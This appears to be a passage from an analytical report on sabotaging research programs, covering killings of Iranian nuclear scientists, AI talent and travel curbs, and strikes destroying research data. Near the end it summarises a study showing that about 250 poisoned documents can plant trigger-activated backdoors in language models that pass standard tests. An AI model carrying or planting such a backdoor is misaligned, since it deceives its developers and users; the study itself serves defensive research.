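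Fear may have done some damage beyond the loss of the scientists themselves. In CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park expect Iran to replace its lost scientists over time, but they think Israel's evident penetration of Iranian institutions will make it harder to recruit for a secret program. However, a former Israeli military intelligence officer told the *Telegraph* that the survivors had seen what happened to their colleagues and remained determined to support the regime. Threats can therefore discourage recruits without persuading experienced scientists to leave.

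Hiding the surviving scientists also disrupts teaching. The Iranian official who described the guarded houses said that scientists who used to teach had been replaced by people with no connection to the nuclear program. Hiding them may keep them alive, but it also keeps them from passing on what they know to students. If this lasts for years, it could matter more than some of the deaths.

The two sides partly agree. The Institute does not claim that Iran can never build a bomb, and the sceptics mostly accept that losing experienced people causes delay. The president of Shahid Beheshti University similarly said that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill. The two sides disagree mainly about how much essential knowledge only the dead scientists had, and there is little public evidence about this. The Institute infers from the program's secrecy that it was much, while the sceptics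 infer from the program's size that it was little.

### Why the delay is hard to measure

Officials published very different estimates of the setback after the June 2025 war. Most come from *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025), and the last is Zarka's claim to the Associated Press.

| Who made the estimate | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | Setback to the program from the American strikes | Perhaps a few months |
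| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Time until Iran could resume enrichment | Months |
| Pentagon | Setback to the program | One to two years |
| US Director of National Intelligence | Time to rebuild the three bombed sites | Years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons | Many years |
| Israel's ambassador to France | Setback from the loss of the scientists | Several years |

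Only the ambassador's estimate covers the killings alone, and he represented the government that carried them out. The other estimates also differ in what they measure, since Iran could take many years to rebuild its industry but much less time to produce one bomb from uranium it already has. Cancian and Park cite two American experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, who thought after the war that Iran could still build a weapon within a year.

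The important measure of sabotage is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the program reaches its goal than it would have without the sabotage. Even perfect information about Iran's progress would show only what happened after the killings, not what would have happened without them. Adding up the delays from each kind of attack would not reveal the effect of the killings either.

Suppose that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium in E years and a working warhead in W years, and that it did both at once. It would have a weapon after T years, where

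T = max(E, W),

because the slower task decides the date. With invented figures, let E be half a year and W one year, so that T is one year. If killings raise W to two years, they delay the weapon by a year. Now suppose that bombing also raises E to three years. The weapon takes three years whether or not the scientists are alive, and the killings have added nothing. But if Iran has a hidden enrichment site that escaped the bombs, E stays at half a year, and the killings are responsible for the whole delay.

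Before the war, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Afterwards, nobody outside Iran knew where all of it was or whether a new enrichment site was working. The killings may therefore account for most of the delay or very little of it.

The same problem affects the earlier killings. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around the time of the killings of 2010 to 2012, while international sanctions restricted what Iran could buy. A nuclear agreement in 2015 then limited enrichment until the United States withdrew from it in 2018. The fact that Iran went on to enrich far more uranium does not show that the killings failed. Many of the scientists were experts in weaponization, and a program can enrich uranium rapidly while it lacks people who know how to build a warhead.

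Zarka claimed that without repeated sabotage Iran would already have had a nuclear weapon, which assumes that Iran had decided to build one. American intelligence judged before the war that Iran was not actively building one, and Davenport notes that neither Israel nor the United States presented evidence of such a decision. If Iran only wanted the option of a bomb, the killings may have increased the time it would later need to build one without delaying anything it had planned. Both CSIS analyses describe rebuilding as a political decision, which depends on what Tehran wants and can afford as well as on what its scientists can do.

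The attacks also made Iran's progress harder to observe. During the war, Iran's parliament passed a law barring cooperation with the IAEA until the country received assurances about the security of its nuclear facilities and scientists. Outside analysts have since had less information about whether the program is recovering.

Publication records offer a way to isolate at least part of the effect. *Disrupting Nuclear Science*, a February 2026 white paper listed on the UVA National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Islamic Republic of Iran* page, uses them to study the consequences of assassination. According to *Generate Plots*, a working notebook from the project, the original idea was to compare the fields of two scientists at Shahid Beheshti University who were attacked on the same day in November 2010. Shahriari died and Abbasi-Davani survived, so the comparison might distinguish the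 effect of losing an expert from the effect of fear.

The method is called difference-in-differences. If a university published A₀ papers in a scientist's field before the attack and A₁ afterwards, and B₀ and B₁ papers in its other fields, the estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

Subtracting the change in other fields removes whatever affected the whole university equally, such as a budget cut, but not what affected nuclear research in particular, such as sanctions on nuclear equipment.

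Comparing the two men also has problems. In the notebook, 25 of Shahriari's 43 research topics are also Abbasi-Davani's, so their fields are hard to separate. Both attacks could have frightened the same colleagues. Abbasi-Davani survived, but his appointment to head the Atomic Energy Organization may also have reduced his research. The biggest problem is that a nuclear scientist who moves from open research to secret weapons work may publish less while contributing more to a bomb. Published papers are therefore a poor measure of how close Iran was to a weapon, though they can show whether a university's research suffered.

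### Other campaigns against scientists

Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" from 1944 to 2025, in which at least four states acted against scientists in nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq. Wellerstein thought in 2012 that killing scientists was a fairly new way of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but these data show a longer history.

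The definition covers capturing, threatening and injuring scientists, as well as killing them, to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The early cases include the Allied and Soviet race to seize German scientists. In an earlier talk, as described by the Notre Dame International Security Center (NDISC), Whitlark counted 48 cases. She remarked that 48 killings would be few if the method worked but many if it did not.

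Jordan and Whitlark conclude that targeting scientists may delay a nuclear program but is unlikely to destroy it, and could even strengthen a country's desire for nuclear weapons. A list of cases can't show how large the delay is, because states are most likely to attack scientists when a program alarms them and other measures seem to be failing. The targeted programs may therefore have been unusually advanced, or run by unusually determined governments, from the start. The attacks could still have slowed these programs even if they later made more progress than others.

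In Iraq, the effect of killing a scientist is hard to separate from the effects of other attacks. In June 1980, an unidentified killer murdered Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear program, in Paris. That year, Mossad also allegedly bombed the home and the firm of an Italian engineer to warn Europeans working on the Iraqi project. A year later, Israel bombed Iraq's reactor. Cancian and Park report that Iraq tried to continue the program in secret but found this extremely difficult. El-Meshad's death may have contributed to the difficulty, but Iraq had also lost its reactor and had reason to expect more bombing.

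An assassination can also fail to delay a weapon because the intelligence behind it is wrong. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, was building a bomb for Hitler. Tobey recounts that in December 1944 an American intelligence officer attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, with permission to kill him if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. Heisenberg gave none, and the officer let him live. Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists who had first suggested kidnapping Heisenberg, said decades later that the idea no longer made sense by 1944 because little was happening in the German program. Killing Heisenberg would not have delayed a German bomb.

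## How much would an AI program lose if it lost researchers?

A program loses most when the people who leave or die knew things that nobody else knows and nobody wrote down. Nuclear weapons designers have a lot of knowledge like this. Most AI researchers probably have less, because they publish their methods, many other people have similar training, and newcomers can learn from quick, cheap experiments. But losing one or two people could badly hurt a small secret program if nobody else understood its data and instruments.

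### What nuclear weapons designers know

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the world could partly forget how to make the bomb. If weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

Their argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which survives as long as somebody keeps the documents, and tacit knowledge, which people pass on mostly in person and which fades when nobody practises it.

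MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a fuller account, also written with Spinardi, based on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but even the best programs left out some of the physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. One tried to write down all this knowledge in a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. Designers estimated that a newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

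History gives these claims some support. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. But Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was a massive task, so missing skills account for only part of the four years.

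The early failures of the Livermore laboratory, founded by the United States in 1952, are easier to interpret. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. Both their inexperience and the new materials and techniques they were trying out contributed to the failures.

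Other evidence suggests that newcomers can get quite far without help. In the secret "Nth Country Experiment", Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they succeeded, though they did not have to build the bomb, so the experiment did not test the skills needed to make its parts. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also had a reason to stress the importance of their own judgement, since a ban on nuclear testing threatened their work.

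Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it.

None of this shows that a program would lose its tacit knowledge if it lost a few people. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a gap of perhaps two generations in which nobody designs a weapon. In a working laboratory, senior designers review one another's proposals and train younger colleagues by working alongside them, so their colleagues share much of what any one designer knows.

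### How AI expertise differs

AI researchers publish a great deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of large language models, had released seven papers on its main models by April 2026. Many Chinese companies also release their models' weights so that others can build on them, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Chinese government has proposed restricting exports of weights and source code for the country's most advanced models, but the draft exempts open-source technology and already public research. One threshold in the draft is two trillion weights, about fifty times as many as Evo 2 has, so most specialized models would be far too small to reach it.

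Many more people are trained in AI than in weapons design. A study by the think tank Carnegie China, cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, tracked 10,280 researchers with work accepted at a single conference, NeurIPS. That is about two hundred times the number of good American weapons designers in the late 1980s. Few of the 10,280 will know anything about sonar, but most could probably learn the field faster than a physicist could learn to design warheads.

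One reason is that they can test their ideas. Nuclear tests were always expensive and few, and since testing ended, the laboratories have had to train people to maintain weapons they can't test. Even replacing the epoxy in an ageing warhead can make designers worry that it will no longer work, according to Gusterson (2005). By contrast, on the rough estimate given earlier, the sonar laboratory could train its full model in five days on one chip. A trainee could make dozens of mistakes in a year and see the result of each.

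Most AI researchers work for private employers, who compete for staff and have to cope with resignations. If someone leaves, the employer can look for a replacement on the open market. Replacing someone is harder for a secret military program, because it needs people whom the government trusts and who are willing to work without publishing.

Researchers' experience with their laboratory's own equipment might still be hard to replace. Suppose the sonar laboratory's model detects submarines almost perfectly in testing, but only because it has learned to recognize a faint electrical hum from the one hydrophone that made all the submarine recordings. A researcher who has worked with that hydrophone for years might suspect this at once, while a newly hired expert in neural networks might take months to find the problem.

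Knowing to be suspicious of such a good result is partly tacit, but somebody could have written in a logbook that the hydrophone hums. Much of what a small program could lose may be ordinary facts like this one, which better record-keeping would protect.

### Is AI talent scarce?

In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) argues that losing AI researchers would do serious damage, and that the United States protects computing power, data, algorithms and energy but leaves talent dangerously exposed. He thinks AI experts, like nuclear scientists, are few and have great military value. As evidence of their value, he cites the billions of dollars that investors have put into companies led by well-known researchers, and reports that Meta offered many OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses.

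A company may pay this much to get only a few months ahead of its competitors, so these sums don't show that a country's AI work would stall without the people who receive them. They are also weak evidence about specialized programs, whose staff are rarely famous or highly paid.

Frazier's other main example is DeepSeek. Only about 200 researchers led the company's progress, and about a quarter of them had spent time at American academic institutions. He infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring those 50 people and impeding their return to China, though he says he is not endorsing the tactic.

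*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) analyzes career records found for 201 of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of these, 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Fifteen still were in 2025, so at most 34 could have been stopped from returning to China. Of the 49, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. More than half of the 201 had never had an affiliation outside China.

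Not all of the 201 were researchers either. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston also relied on an online research catalogue, which lists medical institutions, including a children's hospital, as some authors' current employers. Its records for a few authors may include details of other people with the same name.

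A bigger problem for Frazier's inference is that nobody could have known whom to stop. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and many of the 49 had probably left the United States by then. They had been connected with 65 American institutions in 26 states. To be confident of stopping them, the government would have had to hold back a great many Chinese students and scholars, most of whom would never have worked for DeepSeek.

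The same data partly support Frazier's argument. The 49 were more accomplished than their colleagues, with a median of 565 citations compared with 249 for all the authors studied. The company also relied on a smaller core than the figure of 200 suggests, since only 31 people worked on all five papers. Losing several of those 31 might have done far more damage than losing the same number of other authors.

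But DeepSeek has since recruited widely and survived some losses. By the time Johnston and Zegart updated their study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, the number of DeepSeek authors in it had risen from 223 to 356. The South Korean journalist 이 reports in *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’* that two large Chinese companies, ByteDance and Tencent, had meanwhile each hired a researcher who had worked on DeepSeek's models. One had been central to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek still released major new models in December 2025 and April 2026, though the departures may have delayed them.

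### How many people need to share a skill?

Whether a program can withstand losing people depends less on how many it employs than on how many of them share each essential skill. Suppose a program needs 20 skills, k people have each skill, and nobody has more than one. Over some period, each person has a 10% chance of leaving, falling seriously ill or dying. A skill vanishes if all k of its holders are lost, which has a probability of 0.1ᵏ. The chance that at least one of the 20 skills vanishes is therefore

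1 − (1 − 0.1ᵏ)²⁰.

| People with each skill | Total staff | Chance that some skill vanishes | Average number of skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 60 | 2% | 0.02 |

Having a second person with each skill provides most of the protection against losing that skill. The larger program loses four people on average instead of two, but is much less likely to lose a skill.

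The calculation assumes that losing one person does not make the program more likely to lose another, which is often false. A competitor may hire a whole team, a new visa rule may exclude everyone of one nationality, or an attacker may kill several specialists in the same field, as happened in Iran in June 2025. Suppose that each person still has a 10% chance of being lost, but that if one of the two people with a skill is lost, there is a 50% chance that the other is too. The chance of losing both is then 5%, and the chance that the program loses at least one skill entirely rises from 18% to 64%.

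A very small team can lose many of its skills by losing one person. The agent for the online strategy game described earlier has three named authors. If three people each had a third of the 20 skills, the chance of losing any skill would be 27%, much lower than with 20 separate specialists, but losing one person would remove about seven skills. If all three had every skill, the program would lose a skill only if it lost all three people, a 0.1% chance.

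Losing a skill matters more if it takes longer to regain. Suppose the program with two people for each skill can relearn several lost skills at the same time. If relearning takes six months, the average delay is 0.18 × 6, or about one month. If it takes five years, which is how long weapons designers estimated a newcomer needs to become useful, the average delay is about eleven months. The six-month figure is invented, but the comparison shows why the same losses could do far more damage in weapons design than in AI.

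### Recruitment, visas and travel restrictions

The simplest nonviolent way for a state to take researchers from a rival, or keep its own, is to offer them better jobs. Recruits bring their tacit knowledge with them, so hiring them helps a state that wants to win a race. A state that wants nobody to have a submarine detector gains only if the researchers it recruits then work on something else.

Immigration policy can have the same effect, since a country that gives foreign researchers visas and good reasons to stay deprives its rivals of them. The United States has had limited success in keeping the people who went on to work for DeepSeek. In Johnston and Zegart's 2026 update, 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and longer stays in America did not make them more likely to remain there. Refusing visas would keep some knowledge from such researchers,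 but it would also leave them in China from the start.

Tighter rules may matter most for people who aren't yet famous. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites Li, an analyst in Singapore, who thinks that elite researchers may still have the resources to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Li said that "the tacit layer" stops moving. If so, the United States and China will find it harder to learn what each other's researchers know but don't publish.

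China has increasingly tried to keep its AI experts from leaving. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, important people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. When choosing whom to restrict, officials considered people's importance to the country as well as their seniority and employer. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

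The same month, new rules let the government ban citizens from leaving if it believed they endangered China's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP the terms were vague and easy to adjust, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These measures aim mainly to stop technology from leaking abroad, but they also make it harder for a rival to recruit Chinese researchers. However, a government that restricts its researchers too heavily could lose some of the people it meant to keep. The Straits Times warns that the measures could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and retain staff, and that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the rules apply to them. Hindustan Times reports that entrepreneurs are still moving to Singapore, but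 more discreetly.

### If AI does more of the research

AI systems can now write code and run experiments, which might make researchers easier to replace. Something similar happened in biology with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician who could make it work. Today, as Dennis points out, laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. If an AI system can do a task reliably, losing the person who used to do it matters less.

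Computers took over an enormous amount of calculation in weapons design, but designers were still needed to judge when the results were wrong. The same might be true at the sonar laboratory, where an AI system could write all of the training code and still not notice that the model had learned the hum of a hydrophone. A company's report that AI writes most of its code does not by itself show how much of the remaining work depends on a few experienced people.

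Automation could make a program more vulnerable to losing staff. Suppose AI takes over 15 of the 20 skills in the calculation above, and the program cuts its staff from 40 people to five, one for each remaining skill. The chance of losing at least one skill held by staff rises from 18% to 41%. Keeping a second person for each of the five skills would reduce the chance to 5%.

Automated research also makes computing power more important. When a few people have to design each experiment and interpret the results, the processors may sit idle much of the time. AI systems that work day and night could keep them busy, so losing half the processors would roughly halve the pace of research. A saboteur would then have more reason to attack hardware and less to attack people.

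The hardware that matters for a specialized program may be the data centre of the company whose general model writes the program's code. If the sonar laboratory lost access to such a model, it would need its researchers' skills again, and might no longer have anyone who could do the work unaided.

### Protecting researchers

Frazier proposes several ways for the American government to protect AI experts. One is a voluntary program modelled on witness protection, with guards and possibly a move to a safer city. Another is to subsidize AI companies that improve their employees' security. The smallest step would be a channel for companies to tell the authorities about threats and planned foreign trips.

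Cost is not a strong objection to protecting researchers. Witness protection costs a little over $80,000 per person per year, or about $16 million a year for 200 people. Frazier expects protecting AI experts to cost more, because few would agree to take a new identity. But he thinks the benefits would probably exceed the costs, since an attack on several experts might also frighten others into leaving the field or the country.

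Deciding whom to protect is harder. Frazier leaves open which laboratories and people should qualify, and his examples are mostly famous leaders of large companies. The person whose loss would most harm a specialized program may be an engineer nobody outside it has heard of. Moving experts to the same city would make guarding them cheaper, but Frazier acknowledges that it could also make them easier to find. It would also make losing several at once more likely, since one attack could reach more of them.

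Guards can prevent violence but not resignation or illness. Training a second person in each essential skill limits the loss from all three, and it reduces what an attacker would gain by killing the first person. Hiding researchers to protect them, as Iran has done with its surviving nuclear scientists, can also stop them from teaching their skills to others.

Frazier also warns that experts may have more to fear from their own government than from a foreign one. His example is Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist who travelled the world to study crops. The Soviet government began recording his activities in 1929 because it suspected him of conspiring with its opponents. Officials seized him during an expedition in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

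A government could use the information it needs to protect researchers, such as their travel plans and who contacts them, to control them as well. Frazier therefore wants any program to be voluntary, reasonably transparent and accountable, and the government to consult the experts and an independent civil liberties board. The subsidy for companies carries less risk than the other two proposals because it would not require researchers to report their travel to the government. China's restrictions are meant to protect technology, not the people who develop it, and within about four months they had spread from researchers and executives to their families.

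## What happens when research data are stolen, destroyed or corrupted?

Good records help a program recover when it loses a researcher, but a rival can attack the records too. In the best-known recent cases, theft exposed a program but left its knowledge intact, and destruction did lasting harm mainly to things nobody can copy, such as tissue samples. Corruption could be worse than theft or destruction, but the evidence comes from experiments on language models, whose training data differ greatly from a small scientific dataset.

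### The theft of Iran's nuclear archive

In 2018 Mossad took Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. NDTV's *When Mossad Walked Out Of Tehran With 500 kg Of Nuclear Blueprints* (2025) reports that 50,000 pages were taken. The archive included records of the Amad Plan, Iran's earlier weapons effort. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the archive at a press conference later in 2018.

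According to Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook* (2025), Israel learned from the documents that a supposed carpet factory at Turquzabad, which its intelligence services had not known about, had stored undeclared nuclear material and equipment since 2009. The archive also held photographs of Lavizan, which Israel considers the headquarters of Iran's weapons work in the late 1990s, taken before and after Iran demolished the site in 2002. Mossad already knew about Lavizan, but the photographs gave it evidence.

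The documents also linked individual scientists to the weapons work. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a photograph of Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi at a weapons-related test in the early 2000s, and a memorandum about Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani's proposal for choosing an underground test site. Both men died in the attacks of June 2025. Israel hardly needed the archive to learn about Abbasi-Davani, since the United Nations had sanctioned him in 2007. The United States did not sanction Tehranchi until 2019, a year after the theft, so the documents may have mattered more in his case.

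Keeping good records carries a risk because the records can be stolen. In 2003, Tehranchi advised documenting everything, which would have protected the program if it lost people. Outsiders can read that advice today because Mossad stole the record of the meetings.

Iran probably lost little knowledge in the theft. Mossad took the originals, but Iran apparently had another copy, and many of the scientists who had done the work were still alive. Most of the harm to Iran came from what other states did with the information. NDTV traces Israel's attack of June 2025 back to the theft, though there were seven years of other events in between.

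Theft could hurt a specialized AI program without delaying it. A rival that copied the sonar laboratory's recordings would learn which of its own submarines the laboratory had recorded and which sounds gave them away. It could quieten the machinery that made those sounds. The laboratory would finish its detector on time, but the detector would work less well.

### The second copy

Israel targeted Iran's remaining copy of its nuclear archive during the Twelve-Day War. The Israeli military's statement *Approximately 50 Fighter Jets Struck Infrastructure and Targets* (2025) lists more than 80 targets in Tehran on the night before 15 June, including the headquarters of the defence research organization SPND and "additional targets where the Iranian regime hid the nuclear archive". The military did not claim to have destroyed the archive.

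Israel National News (2025) cites a television journalist's report that the backup copy was a key target, and mentions its "reported destruction". The Institute for Science and International Security says without qualification that Israel destroyed a copy in the basement of the project's headquarters, but is unsure whether the building was SPND's. This doesn't quite match the military's account, which listed the headquarters and the archive's hiding places separately.

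Outsiders may never be able to check. *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, analyses satellite pictures from July and August 2025 that show Iran rapidly demolishing the damaged buildings at SPND's headquarters. The Institute thinks Iran was probably removing evidence of weapons research. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had never managed to visit the site.

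If Iran has a third copy of the archive, the strike destroyed almost no information. Otherwise, the loss depends on which scientists are still alive, because those who remember their work can write much of it down again. Students can also learn from good records after their teachers have died. Israel attacked both the records and the scientists in June 2025, which could do more damage than the same two attacks years apart, because neither could make up for the loss of the other. But the archive was old, and Iran may have recorded its later work elsewhere.

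### The strike on Sharif University

Early on 6 April 2026, during the war that began in February, an air strike hit the information technology centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, one of Iran's best universities. The president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) wrote in an open letter that the strike had destroyed servers and "extensive research data accumulated over decades". He blamed the United States and Israel. Neither country claimed the strike, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*.

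Israel had said it was attacking universities because the Iranian army and the Revolutionary Guards used military infrastructure inside them, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). A student newsletter claimed that researchers had worked on drones in the parts of Sharif that were hit. But a student who worked at the university's AI centre said the centre had no military connection, Hearst's *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (2026) reports. Both claims could be true, because many organizations shared the same building and computers.

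About a month later, the president gave another explanation in a television interview, which Mehr News reported in *ناگفته‌هایی از تخریب مرکز فناوری اطلاعات دانشگاه شریف در جنگ رمضان*. He said the attackers had hit the centre in response to Iran's attack on Oracle, an American technology company, and that some 1,500 companies used the centre. If he was right about the motive, the attackers may have cared more about retaliation than about delaying any particular project.

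The AI centre had spent two years training models in Persian and held critical databases, according to the president. Its staff had trained the models largely by themselves because American sanctions cut them off from much of the world's AI research. If they kept copies of the weights elsewhere, they could run the models again as soon as they found suitable processors. Otherwise they would have to repeat the training, though they would still know which methods had worked.

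Accounts of the lost data differ. In ILNA's *سامانه‌های جایگزین در دانشگاه شریف فعال شد*, a Sharif lecturer said that the university had made backups, and that its emails and the important data on its servers had survived. Mehr News' *اطلاعیه مهم مرکز پردازش سریع دانشگاه شریف* reports that the university's high-performance computing centre, which served more than 8,000 users from the same building, also had backups of its services, websites and financial records.

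These statements are consistent with the president's letter if the university backed up its own systems but not everything that researchers had stored there. Large computing centres commonly expect users to keep copies of their own results. The president also had a reason to stress the loss, because he was asking foreign universities to condemn the attack, while the lecturer was reassuring Iranians that teaching would continue.

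The university began moving services to other places the day after the strike, but a month later it had not started rebuilding. In June the president put the university's war damage at about $48.8 million, according to Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди*. In November, Iranian state media announced a new centre at Sharif for using AI to save energy in industry (Press TV, *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency*, 2026), but this does not mean the university had replaced the centre it lost.

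The strike destroyed the university's servers along with its data, so even an exact list of the lost files would not be enough to work out how much their loss delayed research. Suppose the university needs nine months to replace the servers and six months to reconstruct the data. If researchers can do both at once, they resume after nine months, and losing the data adds no delay. If they can't reconstruct the data until the new servers arrive, they resume after fifteen months, six of which are due to the lost data. Measuring the effect of losing the data would require a case in which only the data or only the servers were lost.

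Hardware seems to have been the bottleneck, at least for services with backups. The computing centre told its users that it could restart once it had a working network and replacement equipment. This fits the earlier finding that processors are a better target when an embargo makes them hard to buy.

### The strike on the Weizmann Institute

Iran's missile strike on the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, makes it easier to judge the value of data separately from that of equipment, because some laboratories lost their instruments and samples but kept their files. Two missiles hit the campus on 15 June 2025 and halted work in 52 laboratories, nearly a fifth of the institute's scientific operations, according to its *Rebuilding life out of loss* (2025).

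Five days after the strike, Iran had not said whether it meant to hit the institute, or why (Free Malaysia Today, *Israeli scientists scramble to save work after Iranian missile hits labs*, 2025). Most of the institute's research is civilian, but it had announced a project with Elbit, Israel's largest defence company, on materials for military use. An Israeli analyst told the Associated Press that he believed Iran had aimed at the institute in response to the killing of Iranian scientists, though he could not be certain (The Independent, *Israeli scientists reel after Iranian missile strikes premier research institute*, 2025).

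One cancer researcher told The Jerusalem Post (2025) that her written data were safe and that she could replace her instruments, but she could not replace the tumour samples her team had collected over five years from patients in several countries. Other laboratories had similar experiences.

| What the laboratory had | What happened to it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computers for analysing images | A few survived, and the service resumed within days | Weizmann Institute of Science |
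| A cancer laboratory's written data | Safe | The Jerusalem Post |
| The same laboratory's tumour samples | Lost for good | The Jerusalem Post |
| Another cancer laboratory's samples | Clinicians can send most of them again, but not six | Weizmann Institute of Science |
| Hundreds of frozen cell lines | Students saved them in spare tanks in the basement | Free Malaysia Today |
| Thousands of genetically modified flies | Lost, in a laboratory that may take years to rebuild | The Independent |

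Calcalist's *Weizmann Institute rebuilds after Iranian missile strike* (2026) reports that the institute had repaired 72 of its 77 damaged buildings nine months after the strike, but the newspaper considers the destroyed research and data beyond recovery. That may be true of some laboratories. Soon after the strike, the president of Ben-Gurion University, who also chaired Israel's council of university presidents, told Calcalist that losing a laboratory with all its samples and documentation was a disaster.

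For an AI program, the files matter more than the samples at first. A laboratory that lost its tissue samples but kept the measurements could still train a model on them. The loss would cause problems later if the laboratory needed to recheck a measurement, or if a better instrument could have extracted more data from the same tissue. A sonar laboratory has no samples to go back to and can't repeat last year's encounter with a submarine, so its recordings are irreplaceable, though they are very easy to copy.

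### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that a small amount of bad data can change a model. The team included researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's input contains a certain trigger. Earlier experiments on backdoors assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models would be safer, because an attacker would have to plant far more bad documents among the billions of good ones.

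Souly and colleagues tested data poisoning by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on much more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, which were meant to make the model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

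The researchers also trained existing language models further on data that included poisoned examples, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For one model, they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered much more than their share of the total, and the model did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the backdoor.

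The experiments show that a model can learn a backdoor from very few documents. The researchers controlled the training data, so they did not test how easily a real attacker could plant those documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors in their newly trained models would survive the later training that companies use to make models helpful and safe. In one experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Producing nonsense is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more examples to learn.

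### Small scientific datasets

Spoiling the sonar laboratory's model might take more than 250 bad clips. The model is probably much smaller than any in the study, it learns from sound instead of text, and it labels clips instead of writing text. The experiment with further training on 1,000 clean examples is the closest comparison in size. But that model had already learned a great deal from other text, which may have helped it pick up a new behaviour from a few examples. A network trained from scratch might need more.

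Suppose, though, that 250 is the right number. A small dataset is then much easier to check, because the bad items make up a larger share of it. If f is the share of bad items and inspectors check n items at random, the chance that they come across at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of items they would have to check for a 95% chance. The first row assumes that ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones. The second row is for Cao and colleagues' collection of ship recordings, divided into ten-second clips, and the third is for a hypothetical set of labelled submarine recordings.

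| Dataset | Share of 250 bad items | Items to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training text of the largest model in the study | 0.00016% | About 1.9 million documents |
| 4,521 hours of ship recordings | 0.015% | About 19,500 clips |
| 1,000 labelled submarine clips | 25% | 11 clips |

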